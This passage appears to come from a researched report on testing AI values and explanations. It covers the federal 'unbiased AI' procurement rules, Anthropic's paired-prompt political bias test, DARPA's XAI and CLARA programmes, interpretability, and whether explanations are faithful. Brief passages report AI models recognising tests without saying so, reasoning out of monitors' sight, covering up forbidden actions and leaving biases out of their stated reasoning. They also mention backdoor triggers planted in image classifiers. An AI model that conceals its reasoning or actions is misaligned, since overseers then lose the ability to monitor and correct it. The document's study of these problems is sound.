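While researchers were trying to grade moral reasoning, the US government set a standard for a different set of values. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

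- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion.

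The second principle forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless a user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Developers can comply by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A model could therefore lean strongly to one side without breaking this rule if the lean was accidental or disclosed. A tester can measure a lean in the answers, but not whether someone intended it. American lending rules have made a similar move from results to intentions, which creates the same difficulty.

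The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as the memo's example of a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics.

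The memo's minimum requirements are for documentation. It sets no passing score and does not require anyone to run a test. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. However, the executive order had directed OMB to avoid being too prescriptive, and a compulsory test chosen in a hurry could have been worse than none. The need for a test also varies with the tool's use. As the memo points out, truth-seeking probably matters more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

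The penalties are more definite than the standard. Contracts must treat compliance as material, which allows an agency to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The vendor then has to pay for taking the model out of service. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

It does not bind national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued templates for putting the principles into its contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the templates give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may have violated the principles. Officials can adapt the templates to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026),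 in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors.

### Do the Pentagon's objectivity benchmarks exist?

A common test could make such decisions more consistent. The January 2026 memo ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", due on 9 April, and the Department of War wanted to use them as a primary criterion for buying models.

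As of early December, eight months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published such a benchmark or publicly reported its progress on one, though it may have one it has not released. MeriTalk's account of the October templates describes documents that vendors may have to supply but mentions no objectivity score.

The Pentagon did look for a general testing system before the deadline. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for a "harness" that could test any developer's model. The harness would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, simulate failing networks, and attack models with hostile prompts. The article does not mention ideological objectivity. The harness is supposed to accept new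 components, so the Pentagon could presumably add an objectivity benchmark once someone had written one.

That would be hard, because the memo does not define objectivity, as the legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* points out. In a comment carried by the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to prioritize.

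Part of his question has an answer. If a model says that each of a hundred trucks has a 70% chance of carrying a missile, testers can later check whether about seventy did. But whether a missile truck should rank above a bridge as a target depends on what the commander wants to achieve and what risks to civilians are acceptable. Testers could score the model's ranking only by adopting somebody's answer to those questions.

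### A paired-prompt test of even-handedness

Developers have gone further than the government in measuring political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one of the most detailed public tests, gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the responses. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay arguing that the Democrats' healthcare policies are better for families, and the other might ask for the same essay about the Republicans' policies. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other is not even-handed.

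This test measures conduct more directly than MoReBench does, since the user wants the model to write the essay. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, including arguments, stories, jokes and analysis.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does the grading. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the method, the grader has three options: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The program reads how much probability the grader assigns to "similarly helpful", and the pair passes if that probability reaches a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the grader gives the two healthcare essays these probabilities:

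| | Democratic essay better | Republican essay better | Similarly helpful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Pass |
| Model Y | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Fail |

Model Y fails even though the grader thinks "similarly helpful" is the likeliest option. The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
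| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal, which is sensible given how close they are. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because Claude's system prompt told it to be politically even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic found that such prompts can make a noticeable difference. Llama is so far behind that small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain its result. All six models are now more than a year old, but Anthropic still tests newer models for political even-handedness, according to a June 2026 system card.

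The percentage does not show which way a model leans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 6% of the 1,350 pairs, or roughly 80. If half of those failures favoured the left and half the right, they might be random variation in quality. If all of them favoured the same side, they would be evidence of political bias, but the score would still be 94%. An agency checking for partisanship would need both the percentage and the direction of the failures.

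A company's model might be biased when it grades itself and its rivals, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But most pairs pass, so two graders who usually answered "similarly helpful" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a modest 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A kappa of 0.55 with 92% agreement implies that the graders would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance.

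The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one of them seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders therefore differed over the standard, specifically whether a polite evasion counts as fair treatment.

### Stated values and behaviour

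Anthropic has published how it wants Claude to behave, so readers can compare Claude's conduct in the company's test with those stated values. Anthropic wants Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also trains its models on written traits, such as a commitment to discuss political topics "as objectively and fairly as possible". In the test, however, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

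A high percentage is not clearly better than a low one, even though both models seem to have departed from their stated values more often than not. Another of the published aims is to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it, and many of the prompts asked for a one-sided argument. A model that kept interrupting a persuasive essay with counterarguments would acknowledge opposing views but neglect this aim. The grading scale reflects this conflict. It runs from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out, and a response counts as acknowledging opposing views if it gets a 4 or 5.

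So a gap between stated values and behaviour is hard to measure unless the statement specifies which value takes priority when two conflict. The research agent with the medicine would also present this problem if its developer had told it both to help sick children and to keep honest records, because either choice would violate one of its stated values.

### Can neutrality be defined without a contested baseline?

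Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a different test, which scores ChatGPT's answers to a representative set of prompts for several types of bias. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI found that GPT-5 showed less political bias than OpenAI's earlier models. This is compatible with GPT-5's fifth place in Anthropic's test, because the companies measured different things and compared different models. But a vendor that can choose the test may be able to choose one that makes its model look good.

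Supporters of the executive order rely on cases where the facts provide a baseline. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that ideologies such as DEI have biased AI outputs and made them less accurate. The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. This example is strong because historians know what George Washington looked like, so a tester can mark such a picture wrong without taking a political position.

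Other parts of the order are more contestable. It defines DEI to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are also subjects of academic research. Suppose an official asks a model why two ethnic groups have different rates of promotion, and the model cites studies of unconscious bias as a possible explanation. That answer could look like ideological dogma, but omitting the studies could violate the truth-seeking principle. OMB's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", which makes its wording more even-handed but also leaves officials to decide what counts as a dogma.

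The most promising way to avoid a baseline is to test for equal treatment. A tester doesn't need to know which party has the better healthcare policy to notice that a model wrote a good essay for only one of them. This works well for disputes about priorities, but less well when the evidence favours one side. Under Anthropic's method, both responses should contain similarly strong evidence. If one user asks what research supports the view that human activity is warming the climate, and another asks the same about the opposite view, an honest model will give the first user much stronger evidence. It could therefore fail the test, while a model that exaggerated the evidence for the second user could pass.

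A test designer can leave out such pairs, but must then decide which questions are settled. The designer must also choose which topics matter and which two positions represent the opposing sides. Anthropic's test gives every pair equal weight and covers mainly American politics. A response that seems moderate in the United States might seem extreme in another country.

Critics of the order have drawn broader conclusions. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* quotes a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan* reports that Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center called the requirement "an impossible standard" and worried that leading developers would have to spend more on auditing their models.

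Tests of neutrality can be useful even though perfect neutrality may well be impossible. Engineers measure how often machines fail, although no machine is perfectly safe. The gap between 66% and 97% in Anthropic's results shows that models can differ a great deal in how equally they treat opposing requests, even if nobody can define a perfectly neutral model.

A more serious criticism is that the order could let officials decide which answers are acceptable. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested to FedScoop that the initiative may come from a desire to control what information AI tools provide. The Brennan Center (2025) predicts that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The government can reasonably refuse to buy a model that gives its staff false answers, but because the principles are vague and the penalties are costly,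 a cautious vendor might also remove accurate statements that an official could dislike. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics pointed out that federal purchasing can also influence what companies sell to everyone else.

A published test would reduce this danger, because vendors and the public could see which answers the government considers biased and dispute those judgments. At present, they have to guess from the two principles and from which complaints officials decide to pursue.

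### DARPA's simulated market

DARPA has proposed testing agents without first defining which traits are harmful or helpful. In September 2026, it invited small businesses to build a simulated market in which AI agents trade with one another. Proposals were due by 23 October.

DARPA wants to discover an agent's "latent behavioral preferences", tendencies that show up in its choices whether or not it would describe itself that way. Each agent places bids that specify what it wants to trade, how much, when and at what price. A simulated news feed changes what the agents know, and they can cooperate with or deceive one another. Testers would need only an agent's inputs and outputs, so they could examine a commercial model without seeing inside it. This makes the method more widely usable than ASIMOV's test ports, but less able to show why an agent behaved as it did.

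In the one-year first phase, contractors must build a working prototype with agents based on at least ten language models. The market must reach an allocative efficiency above 90%, which normally means that trading achieves more than 90% of the gains available if every item went to whoever valued it most. In the two-year second phase, contractors would compare agents with simulated human traders. One agent would stand in for the human user of the system under test, to explore whether that system encourages delusions or erodes military discipline.

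Such a market would measure what agents do over many decisions, which neither MoReBench nor a pair of essays can measure. Trading records would show whether an agent that claimed to value honesty regularly misled other traders. But an agent that bargains ruthlessly over simulated goods may not be ruthless in planning an evacuation, so DARPA would need to show that behaviour in the market predicts behaviour elsewhere.

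The project would also face the baseline problem. DARPA wants contractors to measure how far an agent's decisions differ from those expected of humans, and to identify "behaviors of concern". Differing from people is not always a fault, since human traders panic, collude and bluff. An agent that copied them perfectly would show no error on this measure, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was fit to advise a commander.

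## What did government research on explainable AI achieve?

A simulated market can record what AI agents do, but testers who see only bids and trades learn little about why the agents made them. DARPA had already researched that problem in its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme, which it formulated in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. Machine learning was improving fast, but the most accurate models were often the hardest to understand. DARPA wanted techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019).

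The programme had three technical areas, according to XAITK. In the first, eleven teams built explainable models and the interfaces that presented the explanations. In the second, a twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. In the third, the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation.

DARPA set the developers two challenge problems:

- In data analytics, an analyst searches a huge collection of video, images and text. The AI recommends items and explains why, and the analyst decides which to pursue and which to dismiss as false alarms.
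- In autonomy, an operator sends an autonomous system, such as a simulated drone, on a series of missions. The AI explains its behaviour afterwards, and the operator decides which tasks to give it in future.

Both problems end with a human decision, so researchers could check whether explanations improved it. But the programme's goals did not include testing whether the AI's own decisions were ethical. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) listed what a user should be able to find out, such as why a system acted, when it fails and how to correct it. The evaluation framework described an explanation as something that "justifies" a decision, yet it measured only users' ratings of the explanation, their understanding of the system, their task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately, with "extra credit" for finding and correcting errors. An operator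 who learned that a drone always attacks the nearest vehicle, even an ambulance, would score well on understanding.

### How the main kinds of explanation work

Some models are simple enough for people to read. A decision tree for loans might check whether the applicant has an unpaid debt and then whether her income exceeds a certain amount. A loan officer can follow the applicant's path through these checks, so the model needs no separate explanation.

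DARPA expected readable models to be less accurate. Its graph of this trade-off was "notional", meaning that it did not plot measurements, and some of the programme's results suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes Guided Zoom, a technique that compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence it used in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains, which removed about 11% to 15% of the errors, are modest, but they came from methods that researchers had originally developed for explanation.

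Feature attribution leaves the model unchanged and scores how much each input contributed to an output. For images, the result is often a heat map that highlights the parts that mattered most. For the lender's model, it could be a number of points for each fact about the applicant. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors.

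Suppose that the model starts from an average applicant's score and that only two inputs differ for this applicant. Her income alone would add 10 points, her postcode alone would subtract 20, and both together subtract 14. The separate effects add up to −10, so the two inputs also interact in a way that costs her 4 points. To divide the total, the method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

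| Order | Income contributes | Postcode contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +10 | −14 − 10 = −24 |
| Postcode first | −14 − (−20) = +6 | −20 |
| Average | **+8** | **−22** |

The shares add up to the actual change of −14. In effect, the method has split the 4 lost points equally between income and postcode. For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

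Here *S* ranges over every set of inputs other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the change in the score when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Because 20 inputs form 2²⁰ sets, more than a million, programs often estimate the shares from a sample.

The shares depend on what the applicant is compared with. If the lender compared the applicant with the average approved applicant instead of the average of all applicants, the shares could change even though the model and the refusal stayed the same.

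A share also doesn't predict how much the score would change if an input changed. Suppose a lender gives an applicant a score of 36, and her postcode's share is 22 points. With an average postcode she would score 60, a rise of 24 points rather than 22.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly by describing a change that would have altered the decision. The lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an average postcode, or with an income high enough to add another 9 points. There are usually many such changes, and somebody has to choose which to mention. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with flowers that died because nobody watered them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but most people would mention only the gardener. Programs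 still lacked a general way to make that choice.

Counterfactuals also have to use concepts that people understand. If a car's vision system misses a pedestrian, it may help to know that brighter clothing would have made a difference, but the system's inputs are pixels. Druce and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict how such concepts affect an AI's actions, so their explanations were faithful to the AI only to the extent that the second model was.

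When the researchers tried to explain an AI agent that played the video game Amidar, they couldn't get sensible counterfactuals. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but its score collapsed when the researchers removed the enemies or moved the player to another part of the board. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy to explain. The result was disappointing for the explanation method but useful for testing, because the agent's normal score had hidden the fault.

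Example-based explanation shows the user similar cases. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), a common battlefield injury. It displayed a new X-ray next to examples of what the algorithm had learned to classify as collapsed or normal. According to Turek, radiologists in a user study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. The examples apparently taught them how the algorithm behaved, which should help a doctor decide when to doubt it but does not necessarily improve the diagnosis.

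### Did explanations help people?

Gunning and Aha argue that researchers can judge an explanation only by its effect on the people who use it. They describe four experimental conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and a standard system that cannot produce explanations. Users might do better with the new system than with the standard one simply because the new model is better. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations.

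The main measures follow the steps by which an explanation is expected to help the user. It should first improve the user's mental model, which is their idea of how the system works. Researchers can test this by asking users to predict what the system will do next. A better mental model should then improve task performance and lead to calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only when it is likely to be right. For example, a user who always accepts the advice of a system that is wrong a third of the time trusts it too much.

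About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video, and the rest worked through the experiments alone, many of them online.

Druce and colleagues describe one of these studies in detail. Participants who already knew the strategy game StarCraft II played a small custom version, in which ten marines in two groups defend a base against waves of three monsters. Participants could control both groups or hand one to an AI. They could score up to 300 points per wave, with 20 for each surviving marine and up to 100 for the base's supply depot.

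The researchers deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. In one version, it stopped shooting and walked towards the monsters whenever one was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The researchers measured performance and understanding three times: without the AI, with the AI but no explanations, and after participants saw explanations. The explanations replayed earlier games and listed the factors behind each action, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map.

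After the explanations, participants understood the AI better and performed better. They chose better moments to use it and often lured monsters out of the bottom left so that the AI would keep fighting. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone caused the gain.

The study is encouraging, but Druce and colleagues' article doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effects. The AI's failures were also unusually easy to explain, because the researchers had planted them and each followed a short rule. A fault that emerges in training may not have such a simple description.

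Even under these favourable conditions, participants' mistaken ideas about the AI were hard to change. Some participants wanted to abandon the AI after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, for instance as "scared of the big enemies". To change these ideas, the researchers had participants read explanations aloud and reflect on them several times. A drone operator would rarely have time to do that during a mission.

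Turek concluded from the programme's studies that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. In a project on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone, and also improved safety.

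Some of the most practical results concerned testing. An attacker can tamper with training data so that an image classifier makes a mistake whenever a hidden trigger, such as a patch of colour, appears in a picture. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helped people find this tampering, and a person using it outperformed the automated detectors available in September 2020. Other experiments tested a structured after-action review, a procedure for examining an AI's decisions step by step. Participants who used it found more of the flaws in the AI's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than those who did not.

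The programme fell short of some of its aims. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, but produced only descriptive models. The evaluators had planned to test the developers' systems on common problems, then decided that covering a wider range of tasks would be more valuable, which made the methods harder to compare. By 2021, the programme's managers had concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everybody, and that researchers still needed well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

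Progress on those measures was slow. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed user studies and found that they were still rather sparse and drew hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that the harm from bad explanations usually has several overlapping causes. For example, a method may be technically flawed and a user may also misread its output, so fixing only one problem could leave the user no better off.

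The best recent evidence on how explanations affect decisions is the British credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, because it was large and measured whether people caught mistakes. Explanations helped people slightly in catching a factual error, but the most detailed explanation made a bad rule harder to notice.

That result seems to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Feedback may explain the difference. The StarCraft players watched the AI fail and then learned why, while the participants in the credit experiment had to work out for themselves whether a decision was bad. If so, explanations are more useful to people who can also see how the AI's decisions turned out, unlike a bank employee who refuses a loan and never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

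### CLARA and explanation by proof

In February 2026, DARPA invited proposals for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), a new programme that relies on logical proofs. Companies often attach a separate reasoning tool to a language model as a safeguard. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) says this "tack-on" approach has important limits. The programme aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit rules, in one system.

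*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) cites DeepProbLog, an existing system in which a neural network and probabilistic rules learn together. For example, the network can read handwritten digits while the rules add them up. If the sum is wrong, the correction also improves the network's reading, so the rules are part of how the system learns and not just a check on its finished answers.

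Grosof, who manages CLARA, defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. The system should automatically prove each answer from its rules and data, and the proof also serves as the explanation. In an earlier pilot project he worked on, rules of this kind checked whether transactions complied with a US banking regulation. He estimates that this was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual process and produced about 100 times fewer false alarms. Doing the same for a neural network that has to recognise a lorry in fog will be harder, because that task, unlike a banking regulation, does not come as a set of written rules.

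Another difficulty is the amount of computation. Suppose a system has to reason about 600 statements, each of which may be true or false. In the worst case it needs a probability for every combination, and there are 2⁶⁰⁰ of them, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, probabilities. This saving depends on the groups being independent, and in practice the system may have to learn the groups from data. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) acknowledges that this will be one of the programme's technical challenges.

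CLARA's systems must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing ones. Their proofs must unfold in layers, with an expansion of no more than ten, which apparently means that each step opens into at most ten smaller steps. This limit makes each step easier to read, but a proof three layers deep could still contain a thousand of the smallest steps.

In a marked change from XAI, DARPA does not expect CLARA's research teams to plan for the ethical reviews that experiments on people require, although the programme's independent evaluators might still run such experiments. A machine can check that a proof is valid and count its steps, but XAI found that people sometimes reject correct explanations that they understand. If nobody tests CLARA's proofs on users, DARPA will know that the proofs are readable in form but not whether they help people make better decisions.

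One of Grosof's examples is a weapon with a built-in rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. A prospective applicant asked DARPA how certain the system would have to be that terrorists were using a school before it allowed a bus within the attack area. DARPA replied that the programme focused on providing probabilities and information about how reliable they are. That would be useful to a commander, but the programme leaves the choice of threshold to others.

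CLARA's awards are small, at up to $2 million each for two years of work, whereas DARPA had expected to spend between $800,000 and $2 million a year on each developer team in the XAI programme. DARPA (2026) planned to start CLARA on 22 June, but as of early December it does not appear to have announced the winning teams. If the programme started on time, its first phase will last until about September 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

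### Interpretability of large models

CLARA's researchers may use language models, but the companies that build the largest ones mostly study them differently, through interpretability research. This research examines the numbers inside a trained model, called activations, to find out what they represent and how they affect the model's behaviour. Its most ambitious goal has been to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they work together. A complete description would answer many of the questions on Gunning's list for any output.

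On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted away from this goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

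In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. One well-known puzzle was a neuron in an image model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, as if the model had combined unrelated ideas. Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects pointy objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

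Cammarata then sampled 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Preliminary work on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, put the figure at roughly 90%. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this an important advance but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

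A sample of 500 is large enough to estimate a percentage fairly precisely. What counts as one meaning is less certain, since a label as broad as "pointy objects" can cover many things. The cases in which the neuron did not respond are therefore important evidence that the label excludes something.

Even a correct label for each of the millions of neurons in a large model would not explain the model's behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because a neuron for pointed objects could have a different role when it fires together with another neuron. Similarly, knowing what each word in a language means is not enough to understand a particular sentence.

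Researchers have made more progress with partial explanations for particular purposes. The natural language autoencoder, for example, translates a model's activations into ordinary text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* (2026) reports that the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used this technique to find that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested without mentioning this in its answers.

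Such tools are becoming more necessary because models' written reasoning is getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

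Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. These translations can be wrong even when they read fluently, and the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

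## Can an explanation show that a system behaved ethically?

Suppose that a bank uses such a tool, or some other method of explanation, and gets an innocent account of one refusal. The model turned the applicant down because of his debts, and his religion played no part. The bank can conclude that its model behaves ethically only if four things are true:

1. The explanation is faithful, so the debts really did produce the refusal.
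2. It covers every morally relevant factor, including any that reached the model indirectly.
3. An ethical standard allows a lender to refuse people with such debts.
4. The conclusion holds beyond this case. A model that judged one man properly may still misjudge people in other circumstances.

Most of the evidence for these claims has to come from outside the explanation.

### Is the explanation faithful?

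Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, doubts that anyone can check whether an explanation of a machine-learning model is accurate. These models find patterns that people cannot put into words, so an explanation is a kind of translation, and people cannot check it against the original because they cannot read the original.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by testing an explanation's predictions. If the bank says that the debts were decisive, a tester can lower them in a copy of the application and see whether the model now approves it. The tester could try 200 small variations of the application. If the explanation correctly predicts the model's decision in 180 of them, it is 90% accurate for cases like this one. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test for language models that write out their reasoning. The tester changes the factors presented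 as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

A test like this can confirm that the debts mattered, but religion may have mattered too. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affect a model's decisions but go unmentioned in its reasoning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 versions of 2,500 invented loan applications that differed in what they said about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. For one applicant, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

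The researchers tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions, and found unmentioned effects of between 1.5 and 6 points. Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Some individual results are uncertain, because a language model rewrote the applications and may have changed more than the intended detail, and about a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. But the overall pattern is credible, because the method found 85% of the hidden biases that the researchers had planted in a model to test it.

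Other researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in the thinking it wrote before its answer, and in 11.8% it never did. Somebody who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the full thinking, which some developers hide.

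A model may also write reasons that it doesn't use. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one written step at a time and counting the step as necessary if the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on a set of medical questions. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since a model can have two good reasons for the same answer. Still, the medical result supports the view from earlier research, reported in *Lie to Me* (2026), that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

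According to the studies that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A long calculation is one example. Karvonen and Marks (2025) point out in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that screening job applicants is different, because a model can easily decide first and produce plausible reasons afterwards. So written reasoning may be least reliable for some of the decisions that most need an ethical check.

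Developers can also make a system's explanations look acceptable when its behaviour is not. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that explanation methods that are applied after the fact and have no access to a model's internals cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

### When the forbidden factor has no weight

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave out what matters ethically. For example, a lender might withhold applicants' sex from a model whose only rule is to approve anyone who has worked without a break for the past five years.

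| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No break in employment, so approved | 600 | 400 |
| A break in employment, so refused | 400 | 600 |
| Share of responsibility that feature attribution gives to sex | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |

The zeros are correct, because the model would make the same decision if the lender recorded a woman as a man and changed nothing else in her file. Yet women's approval rate is only two thirds of men's (40/60 ≈ 0.67).

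Reading more explanations would not reveal this, because all 1,000 refused applicants would get the same true reason, a break in employment. Sorting the refusals by sex would show 600 women and 400 men, but that compares outcomes rather than explanations, and it requires a record of each applicant's sex. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore argue that the law must let developers collect data on protected traits, provided they use it only to check the system.

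*Beyond XAI* likens looking for bias with feature attribution to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system is fair if it ignores protected traits. Both approaches miss the employment rule because it disadvantages women without using their sex.

As Coots and colleagues noted, a low ratio may reflect real differences in creditworthiness, so the lender still needs repayment data for people who have taken a break. The explanation at least identifies the rule to investigate.

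### Which standard applies?

A medical example shows why a system's purpose matters. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept many of them alive.

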